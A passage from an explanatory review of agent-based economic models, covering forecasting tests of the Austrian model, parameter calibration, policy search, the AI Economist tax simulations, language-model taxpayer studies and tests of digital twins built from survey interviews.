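Much of the error was scenario error from outside the country. When Poledna and colleagues gave the model the actual paths of exports, imports and government spending, its three-year error fell from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. But actual imports also reveal part of the outcome being forecast, because a growing economy imports more. The test also used revised data, and Austria's input-output tables appear four or five years late, so nobody could have made these exact forecasts at the time.

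### Successors and central banks

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) added a housing market and more varied households to the Austrian-type model and applied it to 38 countries, with one agent for every 1,000 real ones. In 33 countries, the new model had lower errors than both the Austrian-type model and an autoregressive (AR) model on every measure considered. In a separate comparison across countries and starting dates, the evidence favoured the new model over the Austrian type 65 percent of the time.

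*Forecasting economic crises* (Hommes and Poledna, 2026) extends the Austrian model to the euro area and adds the feedback by which falling asset values and tighter credit can worsen each other. The paper tests the model on the 2008 financial crisis, the sovereign debt crisis and COVID-19. According to *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025), the model's forecasts were generally better than those of a VAR and a DSGE model, and significantly so. These crises are a harder test than Austria's calm decade, but the researchers designed the model after the crises, when they knew which mechanisms had mattered.

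Central banks use agent-based models mostly to study financial stability. The Bank of England and several others have simulated limits on how much people can borrow to buy a home, and generally find that the limits dampen swings in lending and house prices but hit first-time buyers hardest. Hungary's central bank has a model that includes all four million of the country's households. Borsos and colleagues write that using agent-based models to set interest rates is "not yet widespread". *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) was intended to influence a British climate decision scheduled for June 2026.

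Canada's central bank has used a version of the Austrian model to explain inflation after the pandemic. One study using the model attributed the inflation first to rising input costs, then to expectations, then to demand from firms that were reopening. Another study using the same model traced the start of the inflation to demand released when restrictions ended in mid-2020. The studies may describe different stages, but a central bank would want to know which cause came first, because raising interest rates works better against excess demand than against expensive imports.

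### Fitting the parameters

Some numbers in an agent-based model can't be looked up, such as how strongly a firm reacts to unsold stock. For simpler models, statisticians pick the value that makes the observed data most probable. Calculating that probability is usually impractical for an agent-based model, because an enormous number of different combinations of hirings and purchases could have led to the same GDP.

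The *method of simulated moments* replaces the probability with a few summary statistics. The modeller runs the simulator with various parameter values and minimises

distance = Σ weight × (statistic in the data − statistic in the simulation)²

Suppose observed unemployment has an average of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The simulation gives an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 with a hiring speed of 0.3, and 5.1 and 1.1 with a hiring speed of 0.4. With equal weights, the squared differences from the observed values add up to 0.29 for the first speed and 0.02 for the second, so the modeller chooses 0.4. Matching different statistics might have led to a different choice.

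*Simulation-based inference* produces a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single one. In its simplest form, the modeller draws thousands of parameter values at random, simulates each, and keeps those whose output resembles the data. A newer method, neural posterior estimation, trains a neural network on pairs of parameters and simulated outputs, then uses it to calculate a probability for each set of parameters from the real data. Wiese and colleagues used such methods on the seven parameters that mattered most, five of which govern how much firms decide to produce.

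Once trained, such a network can analyse new data with very little computation, but *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) warns that it may do badly on an economy unlike those it was trained on. The paper proposes retuning it with a limited number of new simulations. A deeper problem is that the network is trained only on the simulator's output. If the simulator lacks a mechanism that exists in the real economy, the network still returns probabilities for the parameters, which may look precise.

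### Same inflation, different rules

Even a perfect fit can leave the rules undecided. Suppose every firm's costs rise by 1 percent a quarter, and consider three ways firms might set prices (adding percentages and ignoring compounding):

- **Lottery:** each firm has a 10 percent chance each quarter of resetting its price, and then catches up with its costs.
- **Schedule:** each firm catches up every tenth quarter, with a tenth of firms doing so each quarter.
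- **Threshold:** a firm raises its price by 10 percent whenever its costs have moved at least 10 percent ahead of it.

All three produce inflation of 1 percent a quarter. Now the government considers an energy tax that would add 5 percent to every firm's costs at once.

| Pricing rule | Inflation per quarter before the tax | Inflation in the first quarter of the tax | Inflation over the first year |
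| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | 1% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Schedule | 1% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Threshold | 1% | 6% | 9% |

Under the first two rules, only a tenth of firms can react each quarter. Under the third, the tax pushes six in ten firms over the threshold in the same quarter, compared with one in ten normally. A government that will tolerate 7 percent inflation for a year would introduce the tax if it believed either of the first two models and reject it if it believed the third.

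All three models reproduce known patterns. That test would rule out a model with no inflation at all, but Poledna and colleagues warn that a model with enough free parameters can match almost any pattern. Held-out forecasting can catch a model that fitted noise or started from the wrong state, but it can't distinguish these three, because all of them correctly forecast 1 percent as long as costs rise steadily.

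Data on individual firms are better at distinguishing these pricing rules. Under the lottery, some firms raise prices by 1 percent and others by 30, while under the threshold rule every rise is exactly 10 percent, so shop-level records would rule out one or the other. Under both the schedule and the threshold rule, each firm raises its price by 10 percent every ten quarters, so the records could separate those two only if they covered a sudden jump in costs.

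*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) forecasts Austrian growth with a whole-economy model of about 2,000 agents who form no expectations. New firms appear where customers can't buy what they want, and firms that run out of money disappear. The only data about Austria are one year's input-output table, the size of the workforce and a normal unemployment rate. In five ordinary years the forecasts missed by an average of 0.42 percentage points, which is comparable to the error of good professional forecasters. The average miss over all nine years tested was 1.22 points, which implies an average of about 2.2 for the other four.

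Jaraiz concludes that the input-output table matters more for accuracy than the rules of behaviour, because the Austrian-type model uses very different rules and its forecasts are also competitive. The evidence from other countries is mixed. Forecasts for Sweden were nearly as good as those for Austria, but forecasts for Germany were too high by 3.7 points on average, and the model predicted that the French economy would grow by 11.7 percent in 2017, when it grew by 2.4 percent.

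If Jaraiz is right about Austria, forecasts of its economy are poor evidence that any model's rules are correct, and a planner needs correct rules. The rules mattered a great deal when Jaraiz simulated the pandemic. Simulated output fell by 4.6 percent in the first year, compared with 6.6 percent in reality. It then rebounded by 13.5 percent, compared with 4.6 percent in reality, because simulated firms rushed to fill every gap as soon as the restrictions ended.

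### Tipping points, and whether to forecast at all

In the simulated Austria, a bankrupt firm lays off workers, who spend less, which can bankrupt other firms. If each failure causes b more on average, and b is less than 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b) failures, including the first.

| b | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total failures | 5 | 10 | 20 | no limit until firms run out |

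If the data can only narrow b to between 0.85 and 1.05, the model's forecast ranges from about seven failures to a collapse. Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013), in *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*, found a similar boundary between stability and collapse in simple simulated economies. Unemployment stays low as a parameter changes, until the economy suddenly collapses. Adding inflation and deflation to the model did not significantly move the boundary.

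Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a physicist who co-wrote that paper, concludes that economists should mostly give up on precise forecasts. In *To make sense of complex systems, send in the agents*, he argues that the probability of a rare event can depend so strongly on a model's parameters that nobody can know it, even if every rule in the model is correct. He would instead use agent-based models as "scenario generators" to discover crises nobody had imagined and the feedback loops behind them. In a later paper, *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (2024), he recommends mapping a model's regimes before calibrating it.

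Searching for regime changes in a model with dozens of parameters is more practical than it sounds, because most combinations of parameter changes hardly affect the output. Modellers call these directions *sloppy* and the few that do affect it *stiff*. *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Agent-Based Models* (2021) reports a case in which the stiffest directions pointed towards the nearest regime change, so a search can follow them to find it.

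J. Doyne Farmer, an Oxford economist and co-author of the 38-country model, disagrees. In a 2009 passage quoted in the slides *Developing a Unified Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Forecasting and Policy Analysis*, he and Duncan Foley wrote that useful forecasts were possible in principle, but "a huge undertaking" like climate modelling. Wiese and colleagues argue that forecasting real data shows whether a model represents a particular economy, which gives people more reason to trust its answers about policies. A model used only for scenarios can't be publicly proved wrong in the same way, and it may produce crises that could never happen.

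Bouchaud also cites climate science, but for its use of scenarios. Both are partly right, since climate scientists test their models on past data and still publish several possible futures. Farmer's approach can expose a bad model fairly quickly when a country's economy is far from a boundary, but near one, small calibration errors matter enormously and a good forecasting record from calm years is little help. Forecasting can eliminate bad models in either case, but the pricing example shows that it can't establish that the remaining models are reliable for choosing policy.

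### Searching for the best policy

Finding a good policy by trial and error takes a lot of computation when each policy needs hundreds of runs. Munson and colleagues use a *Gaussian process* as a statistical stand-in for the simulator. It uses the policies already simulated to estimate the result of every other policy and how uncertain each estimate is. If tax rates of 10, 20 and 40 percent have scored 5, 8 and 6, it might put the peak somewhere between 20 and 30 percent. The search next simulates a rate that looks promising or whose estimate is very uncertain, then updates the estimates and repeats. This method found good policies quickly in Sugarscape, a classic model of a harvesting society.

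Replacing the simulator with a faster stand-in could greatly reduce computing time for a national model. Planners could then search many more policies, but this exposes them to the optimizer's curse, in which the policy that scores best tends to be one whose benefits are overestimated. The stand-in also copies the simulator's structural errors.

Agent-based models attract interest because they could help planners find less harmful policies. In one study that Borsos and colleagues describe, researchers simulated supply chains linking Hungarian firms to find the way to cut emissions by 20 percent with the smallest losses of jobs and output. In the simulation, the best plan reduced jobs and output by about 2 percent, while targeting the largest emitters reduced jobs by 28 percent and output by 33 percent. The difference would probably be smaller in practice if firms can replace a lost supplier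 more easily than they can in the simulation.

Which policy wins also depends on how the program turns a simulated history into one score. Suppose welfare over four years is 8, 8, 8 and 4 under policy A, and 5, 6, 7 and 8 under policy B. A has the higher average, 7 against 6.5, but B is higher in the final year, 8 against 4. Either measure is defensible, but it can cause problems if the software searches for policies using the average and then picks the winner using the final year.

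Zhang, Nie and Zhao (2026), in *Metric Aggregation Divergence*, found that EpidemiOptim, a published toolbox for choosing epidemic controls, scores policies differently during the search and the final selection. The two stages disagreed about the best policy in 64 percent of 500 runs of a replica. The practical difference was smaller than one might expect from that rate, because nearly all the winning policies imposed close to the maximum restrictions and differed mainly in when to start.

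In a toy ecological model, scoring policies inconsistently across stages led to the wrong choice in 83 percent of 300 trials, but Zhang and colleagues had deliberately built the model so that welfare rises and falls over time. The problem disappears when the two scoring methods rank policies almost identically, as they did in a test on simulated businesses. Running more simulations doesn't help, because the disagreement isn't caused by chance. Zhang and colleagues fixed the inconsistency by making every stage call the same scoring function, which added about 3 percent to the running time. People still have to decide whether that function should give more weight to average welfare over the years or to welfare in the final year.

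### When some of the agents are AI

All these models rest on records of what people and human-run firms did. If AI systems take over a large share of buying, hiring and pricing, those records may no longer be a reliable guide to behavior. If firms let software that checks costs every hour set their prices, the 5 percent energy tax would reach customers within days, and the lottery, the schedule and the threshold would all be wrong, however well each had fitted the past. The Lucas critique concerns people who respond differently because the policy has changed, but this problem could arise under the same policy because the decision-makers had changed.

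When firms misjudge demand independently, their errors mostly cancel out, but firms that rely on the same AI system may all err in the same direction. A model that draws each firm's errors independently would miss the resulting glut or shortage. It is also unclear what to count as one agent. The Austrian model takes its numbers of people and firms from official registers, but a single AI system might act for thousands of firms.

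Finance has had fast automated traders for years, and central banks have simulated them. In one Bank of England study, faster trading led to more *flash crashes*, in which prices plunge and recover within moments. Automatic pauses in trading made these crashes rarer and smaller. A model that advances one quarter at a time can't represent events this brief.

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models AI mainly as something that firms use and somebody owns, and the best policy depends on who owns it. Progressive and wealth taxes reduce the inequality AI causes if the country owns the AI. If the country pays foreign owners for it, a wealth tax on residents misses the money going abroad, so a levy collected where the AI earns its revenue works better. Wossnig ranks policies instead of making forecasts, which is sensible given how much is unknown. But the simulated households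 avoid taxes about as much as people did in past studies, and cheap AI tax advice could change how much real households avoid.

Researchers can run copies of an economy's AI agents in a simulated market and observe their behaviour, which they can't do with its human participants. Central-bank researchers have already replaced fixed rules in macroeconomic models with learning programs. But those programs learn whatever works in the simulated economy, which may not work in the real one. Companies also replace their AI systems often, while economic statistics arrive months or years late, so firms may have switched to a new system before the data could confirm a model of how the old one behaves.

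## Tax policy designed by AI in simulated economies

If the households in an economic model follow fixed rules, a planner who tests a new tax on them may learn only how people behaved under the old one. One way round this is to let the simulated people learn what to do under each tax. The best-known system of this kind is the AI Economist, which a team at the software company Salesforce built to train simulated workers and a simulated tax authority at the same time. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) reported in *The AI Economist* that its taxes beat a leading formula from economic theory by 16 percent, a widely quoted figure that measures something quite narrow.

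### Four workers on a map

The original economy has four workers on a grid. They walk around, collect wood and stone, trade these for coins, and build houses. A house uses one unit of each material and earns its builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on the worker's skill. The coins come from an outside market that the simulation does not model. In the second version of the system, described in *The AI Economist* by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), each worker tries to maximise

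utility = (C^0.77 − 1) / 0.77 − L

where C is the worker's coins and L is the total effort spent. The power of 0.77 makes an extra coin worth less to a rich worker than to a poor one. Suppose a worker with 100 coins can earn 11 more by building a house, which takes 2.1 units of effort. Without taxes, the coins add about 3.8 units of utility, so the house is worth building. If a tax takes half of them, they add only about 1.9, and the worker is better off resting.

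Without taxes, the least skilled workers learn to sell wood and stone, and the most skilled worker learns to buy materials and build. Zheng and colleagues take this specialisation as evidence that the simulation is realistic. It is fairly weak evidence, because they gave the workers different skills and a market to trade in, and almost any sensible learner would then specialise.

### What the planner sees and wants

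Each simulation run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, modelled on the US federal brackets. In the 2021 version it can choose any multiple of 5 percent, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers. The planner receives data on each worker's coins, materials, trades and earnings, but not on their skills or how hard they worked.

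The planner's main objective is

score = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − G × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of workers and G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 if everybody has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. For four workers, the score works out as

score = 2 × poorest + 4/3 × second poorest + 2/3 × second richest + 0 × richest

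If four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 60 coins, productivity is 120, equality is 0.56 and the score, their product, is 67. Giving the richest worker an extra coin leaves the score unchanged, because the fall in equality cancels the gain in productivity. Under this objective, the richest worker therefore matters only as a source of tax and as a customer for the others. That is a strong moral position, and it is easy to miss in a phrase like "balancing equality and productivity". The planner can use other objectives, and the 2021 paper also uses a weighted sum of the workers' utilities that favours the poor.

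### How both sides learn at once

The workers and the planner use neural networks that start with no knowledge of economics. They learn together, because if the workers never learned to work less in response to taxes, a 90 percent tax would seem to raise a lot of money. Training takes hundreds of millions of steps, and the workers act at every step while the planner acts once a year. The training program then adjusts the networks so that workers become more likely to repeat choices that raised their own utility, and the planner becomes more likely to repeat choices that raised the score.

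This kind of training is unstable because each side's best choice changes as the other side learns. A simulated worker taxed at 95 percent early on may learn to stop working altogether. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then capped the rates at 10 percent and gradually raised the cap to 100. In 2021 they also kept the planner's choices highly random at the start, so the workers learned to respond to many different taxes before the planner began to optimise.

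High earners among the simulated workers learned to pay less tax by alternating between years of high and low income. Suppose the rate is 50 percent on the first 50 coins earned in a year and 20 percent on the rest. A worker who earns 50 coins in each of two years pays 50 in total, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 100 in the second pays 35. Nobody had programmed this strategy, so simulating workers who learn has an advantage over simulating workers who follow fixed rules.

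### The check against a known answer

In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best tax rate at each level of income:

rate = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

Here g is how much society values an extra coin for people above that income, compared with an extra coin for the average person. The number a is higher when few people earn much more than that income. The *elasticity* e is the percentage by which income falls when people keep 1 percent less of each extra coin they earn. With g = 0 and a = 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 36 percent, and an elasticity of 3 gives 14 percent.

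The formula is exact only in a simple economy, so Zheng and colleagues simulated one. It has 100 workers who choose only how many hours to work, and no worker's choice affects another's pay. The AI Economist arrived at nearly the same tax schedule as the formula, with no statistically significant difference in welfare. This is good evidence that the program can solve the problem it was given, but it is verification rather than validation, because it doesn't show that real people respond to taxes as the simulated workers do.

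### What the 16 percent measures

In the four-worker economy, where no exact answer is known, the average score (equality times productivity) was 16 percent higher under the AI's taxes than under Saez's formula. This doesn't mean anyone was 16 percent richer. Compared with no taxes, the AI's taxes raised equality by 47 percent and lowered productivity by 11 percent, which raised the score by about 31 percent.

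The size of the AI's gain also depends on how well the researchers set up the formula. In 2020 they estimated the elasticity by regression, using the simulated workers' incomes and tax rates. In 2021 they tried a range of values and found that the formula worked best with an elasticity of about 3, although a regression gave 0.87. Compared with this better-tuned formula, the AI's gain was 12 percent with four workers and 8.6 percent with ten. On the other objective, the weighted sum of utilities, the gain was 8 percent with four workers and 2 percent with ten. The simulation had also changed in other ways, so the better-tuned formula may not explain the whole drop from 16 to 12 percent.

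The elasticity is oddly high because Saez's formula ignores how workers affect one another's earnings, and a higher value partly makes up for the omission. When the tax on the most skilled worker rises, that worker buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the poorest workers earn less even though the tax doesn't apply to them. A similar effect could occur in a real economy, but one builder's purchases matter far more among four people than in a country of millions, so the simulation is a poor guide to its size.

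### The experiment with human players

Zheng and colleagues also tested the taxes on people, which few studies of this kind do. They recruited players in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Groups of four played a version of the game for five minutes under each of four tax systems, in random order: no taxes, the US federal rates, Saez's formula and a schedule from the AI Economist. Players got $5 plus a bonus that depended on their utility in the game, and earned $11.26 on average for about half an hour.

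The experiments with people ran in two batches, of 58 and 57 participants. In the first, the AI's schedule scored about the same as Saez's formula on equality times productivity, and the only alternative it beat by a statistically significant margin was having no taxes. In the second, it did significantly better than all three alternatives on a different measure, utility weighted towards players with fewer coins. The 16 percent advantage over Saez in simulation did not carry over to people, but the schedule still worked reasonably well even though the researchers had not retrained it.

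Several details weaken these results. The researchers turned off trading because they could not design a usable interface for it, which removed the interaction between workers that explains much of the AI's advantage in simulation. The screen showed players how many more houses would be profitable to build, which probably made them behave more like the simulated workers. The researchers also divided the bracket limits by three because people earned less than the AI workers. They dropped 14 of the 125 games for low productivity, which they attributed mostly to bad connections and idle players. But productivity is part of the score, so dropping these games could bias the comparison if one tax system led more people to give up. In the first batch, the researchers treated the four players in each game as separate data points in the statistical test, although they shared one score, which makes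 the evidence look stronger than it is.

Some players also blocked others from reaching materials or trapped them in corners, which the AI workers did not do. People will probably surprise the designers more often when their salaries are at stake than they did in a five-minute game with one product.

### A response the workers could not make

The 2021 paper argues that the AI Economist does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because its workers adapt to every tax. This holds only for the responses the simulation allows. Each worker has 50 possible actions: moving in one of four directions, making one of 44 kinds of bids and offers, building a house, and doing nothing. Workers can't hide income, all of which the planner observes, and they can't move abroad or vote the planner out. They also can't pay for training or machines, so the simulation leaves out the damage a tax can do by discouraging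 investment.

Leaving one action out of a simulator can reverse its ranking of two tax schedules. Suppose three workers earn 20 coins each and a fourth earns 100. The planner can tax income above 40 coins at either 20 or 50 percent, and it shares the revenue equally among all four. In the simulator, the only response to the higher rate is that the top earner works less and earns 90.

| | 20% above 40 coins | 50% above 40 coins |
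| --- | --- | --- |
| Top earner's income | 100 | 90 |
| Tax revenue | 12 | 25 |
| Coins for each of the other three | 23 | 26.25 |
| Score in the simulator | 92 | 105 |
| Score if the top earner can hide income | 92 | 85 |

The planner picks the 50 percent rate. If an accountant will hide income for a fee of 30 percent of the amount hidden, the result can change. At the 20 percent rate, the fee exceeds the tax saved. At the 50 percent rate, a top earner who hides 40 coins saves 20 in tax, pays a fee of 12 and loses 5 from their share of the revenue, for a net gain of 3. Revenue falls from 25 to 5, which makes the 20 percent rate the better one. It is better whenever the top earner would hide more than 26 coins at the 50 percent rate. If the top earner emigrated instead, equality would be perfect and the score would be 60.

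More training would not correct this mistake, because the workers can't learn to do something the program doesn't allow. The human experiment would not have revealed it either, since the players had no accountant. A planner that searches billions of schedules is also likely to favour those whose costs the simulator leaves out, which is a form of model exploitation. The 2020 version set a higher top rate than either the US system or Saez's formula, which may well have been right for the simulated workers but is no reason to raise the top rate in a real country. Zheng and colleagues said in 2020 that they did not endorse the schedule for the real economy, and in 2021 that their results were not ready for use as real policy.

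### The pandemic version

The simulated workers' behaviour was not fitted to data about real people. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) fitted a version of the system to American data on COVID-19. The learners in this version are the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., which choose how strict their restrictions are, and the federal government, which chooses how much to pay citizens, up to about $55 per person per day. Each government maximises a weighted sum of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index.

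The researchers fitted the simulator to 2020 and tested it on the first four months of 2021. Given the restrictions that states actually used, it explained 54 percent of the variation in unemployment and 35 percent of the variation in deaths. That is a respectable forecast, but planning also requires predicting what would have happened under other restrictions. In the simulator, the AI's plan raised federal welfare by 4.7 percent compared with the actual policies. It imposed strict measures early and relaxed them sooner, with far fewer deaths and somewhat higher average unemployment. The AI also had the benefit of training on a simulator fitted to data from the rest of 2020, which no government had in March of that year.

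Spending depended heavily on the choice of weights. With the default weights, the AI-controlled federal government paid out $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the weight of health relative to the economy in the federal objective, it paid out $4.4 trillion.

To test the plan's robustness, the researchers changed how strongly restrictions affect transmission by up to 15 percent in either direction, and how strongly they affect unemployment by up to 50 percent. The AI's plan still beat the real one in most combinations, but not in some of the more extreme ones. This is a useful test for errors in those two parameters, but it can't detect errors in the model's structure. The researchers name several likely sources of structural error, including the simulator's assumptions that the virus never crosses state lines and that people never tire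 of restrictions.

Ordinary people in this version no longer learn, which in one respect makes it a step back from the tax game. The simulator computes transmission as a linear function of the restrictions 29 days earlier. The researchers chose that delay because it gave the strongest correlation, and they acknowledge that they have no data to rule out a spurious one. They call the work a proof of concept and do not endorse using its policies for actual policymaking.

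### Language models as taxpayers

Later systems replace the trained workers with language models that act as taxpayers. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with Llama 3.1, a small open model. Each worker has a written biography and an earning power drawn from US Census Bureau data, and chooses how many hours to work. The planner, also a language model, reads a record of past taxes and their results and proposes new rates without retraining.

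In the main version, the model also determines whether each worker would be satisfied with the tax, and a dissatisfied worker loses a large fixed amount of utility. One simulated entrepreneur was satisfied partly because they kept 68 percent of each extra dollar, above a target of 65. The planner's taxes raised welfare by 93 percent over the US federal rates. Much of that gain may come from avoiding the penalty for dissatisfaction, whose size is assumed.

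The abstract reports an improvement on Saez's approach, but in the paper's main comparison a Saez schedule did better, with a gain of 114 percent. The comparison slightly favors that schedule over the planner's, because the search for it started from the planner's solution and looked for something better nearby.

Karten and colleagues also let workers vote for a new planner each year. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third about 25 percent worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the taxes the winner set. Elections could therefore change the result substantially, although real voters have parties, habits and more than one issue to think about.

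*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households for 120 months. Each month, a language model reads a description of a household, such as a 58-year-old newspaper deliverer in San Antonio, along with its income, savings, prices and tax rates. The model then outputs the household's willingness to work and the share of its money it will spend. Another language model sets the taxes and is told to build the society it considers best. Over the long run, its taxes gave a better combination of equality and productivity than Saez's formula, the US rates or no taxes. Results were similar with other language models as the government, though with one of them the advantage faded after about 100 months.

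Neither paper's main experiments compare the simulated responses to a tax change with those of real taxpayers. Karten and colleagues matched the distribution of incomes to census data, which makes the simulation's starting state realistic, but not necessarily its behaviour. Wang and colleagues list "empirical validation" among their contributions, by which they mean that their planner outperformed the other tax systems in their own simulation. Their prompt also tells households to pay attention to the current tax rates, which real taxpayers are rarely told to do.

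Having no taxes gives the highest productivity in the AI Economist simulation and the lowest in TaxAgent, although both measure productivity by how much wealth people have. One reason may be that in TaxAgent, wages and prices depend on how much households spend, so giving money to people who will spend it can help the whole economy. In real economies, taxes may both raise and lower productivity, and a government would need to know which effect is stronger before it raised or cut them.

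The checks may be missing partly because of the difference in habits that Rawat describes, since econometricians expect a model to yield claims that data could prove false. Wossnig's simulation of an automated economy does at least draw on past studies of tax avoidance. A stronger test would be to apply a past reform to the simulated taxpayers, record how much they work and how much income they hide and report, and compare the results with tax records from before and after the reform. The language models should not be able to recognise the reform, since their training data may describe its results.

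## Simulated populations of language-model agents

Researchers have asked language models to imitate taxpayers, voters, shoppers, patients and the residents of imaginary towns, and several companies now sell such simulations to businesses. A planner could test a reform on thousands of simulated citizens in an afternoon, before announcing it. The results are useful only if real people would respond in much the same way, and researchers have tested this far more thoroughly for survey answers than for behaviour.

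### Making a model stand in for a person

The simplest method is a demographic prompt. The researcher writes a description such as "You are a 45-year-old married nurse in Ohio who usually votes Republican", adds a survey question, and records the model's answer. Repeating this with a thousand descriptions, in proportions that match census data, produces an artificial survey sample.

A longer prompt can describe one real person, and researchers often call the result a *digital twin*. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice about their lives and opinions, for about two hours each. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To question a twin, the researchers gave the model that person's transcript, their answers to other survey questions, or both, and told it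 to imitate the person.

*Fine-tuning* changes the model instead of the prompt. A training program uses many records of people's choices to adjust the model's parameters so that those choices become more probable outputs. This works best with records of how other people answered the same question, which a planner won't have for a policy that nobody has proposed before.

In a simulated society, the agents must be able to affect one another. In *Generative Agents* (2023), an experiment with 25 agents in a simulated town called Smallville, each agent had a written record of what it had seen and heard. When an agent had to act, the program selected relevant memories, put them in the prompt, and had the model generate a plan or a line of speech. That line could then enter other agents' memories. Later projects have linked far more agents. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study that uses simulated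 adults to evaluate Canada's AI strategy, mentions an experiment that tested a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents.

### How large the simulations are

The largest population figures in this field are counts of descriptions of people, not of people whose decisions have been simulated. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), an overview of the field from a Chinese technology site, reports that the MatrAIx project, led by researchers at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere, has 8.3 billion descriptions, about one per living person. In 400 controlled experiments, the project's agents behaved as their descriptions specified 91.5 percent of the time, but this doesn't show that real people who fit those descriptions would behave the same way.

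Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S²-MAS*, built 500 million household descriptions from survey data and simulated 12 million of them. Each household chose whether to postpone a large purchase, borrow half the price or borrow all of it. It made this choice twice, once with the price and credit limit both set at 20,000 yuan and once with both at 30,000. An ordinary accounting program then calculated the household's finances for the next twelve months. The 24 million choices took 14 graphics processors just under four hours. But the households never traded, talked or competed with one another, so this was a very large survey rather than a simulated society.

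On average, the higher figures raised a household's yearly spending by 2,887 yuan. All 2,364,307 households whose decision-maker was 65 or older put off the purchase both times, and it is hard to believe that real pensioners would all do the same. Simulating more households would not correct this, because they all run on the same model. Li and colleagues advise checking the age pattern against real demand before using it in a forecast.

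Two rival companies, Simile and Aaru, attract most of the commercial attention. Simile builds digital twins from interviews, and Aaru builds simulated crowds from public and licensed data. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a critical test of digital twins, reports that Simile had recently raised $100 million. In September 2026, Huxiu put Simile's value at $2 billion and Aaru's at nearly $1 billion. Simile's founders include Park and two of his co-authors, so some of the best evidence for digital twins comes from people with a financial interest in them.

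Huxiu also reports that Simile built 400,000 twins for the pharmacy chain CVS to help get patients to take their medicine, and that Aaru repeated a complicated survey for the consultancy EY in one day and got closely matching results. Huxiu gives no error figures for either project. Matching an existing survey is easier than predicting a new one, particularly if the model's training text included the results.

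### Four ways to be accurate

A simulated population can be accurate about individuals, averages, the effect of an intervention or how a society develops, but accuracy about one doesn't guarantee accuracy about another.

Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents support a congestion charge. A simulator that predicts "yes" for everyone predicts 60 residents' views correctly but puts overall support at 100 percent. One that assigns "yes" to 60 residents at random gets overall support exactly right but predicts only about 52 residents' views correctly.

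The council then sends out a leaflet, and real support rises from 60 to 63 percent. A simulator that predicts 58 percent without the leaflet and 68 percent with it is off by at most 5 points, but it estimates the leaflet's effect at 10 points instead of 3.

A simulator that gets the leaflet's direct effect right can still get the total effect wrong once residents talk to one another. If each person who changes their mind persuades 0.5 others on average, the leaflet's 3 converts become 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6. If the simulated residents follow one another too readily and the figure is 0.8, the 3 become 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15.

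### Predicting one person's answers

Park and colleagues first posted their study in 2024 and have since rerun it with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. They tested the twins on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, after removing questions that overlapped with the interview. They asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later, because a twin should not be expected to match a person's answers better than the person does.

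| Source of the predicted answers | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with both, fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interviews and surveys clearly helped. Together they closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic prompt and the participants' own consistency.

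The 2024 version became known for the claim that its twins reproduced participants' answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants did themselves when asked again. People often wrongly shorten this to "85 percent accurate". In the current results, the interview twins score 87 percent on the same relative measure, but giving everybody the most common answer scores 75 percent, so most of the twins' score can be achieved without knowing anything about the individual.

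The twins did much worse at predicting what people do with money. The participants also played five economic games for real payments, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information were off by 0.29 on average, slightly more than the 0.28 error from predicting the group's average choice for everyone.

In a harder test, Peng and colleagues took an existing panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions and used those answers to build a twin of each person. They then gave the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 preregistered outcomes. The topics included hiring by algorithm, sharing misinformation and online privacy.

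The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was 0.20, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together and 0 that they were unrelated. Twins given only demographic information reached 0.15. Both kinds of twin were about 75 percent accurate, measured by how close their answers were to the person's on the response scale, while random answers scored 63 percent. The researchers used GPT-4.1, but newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall.

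Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- **Insufficient individuation.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model told nothing about the person than to the person's own.
- **Stereotyping.** They were closer still to the answers of twins with only demographic information.
- **Representation bias.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
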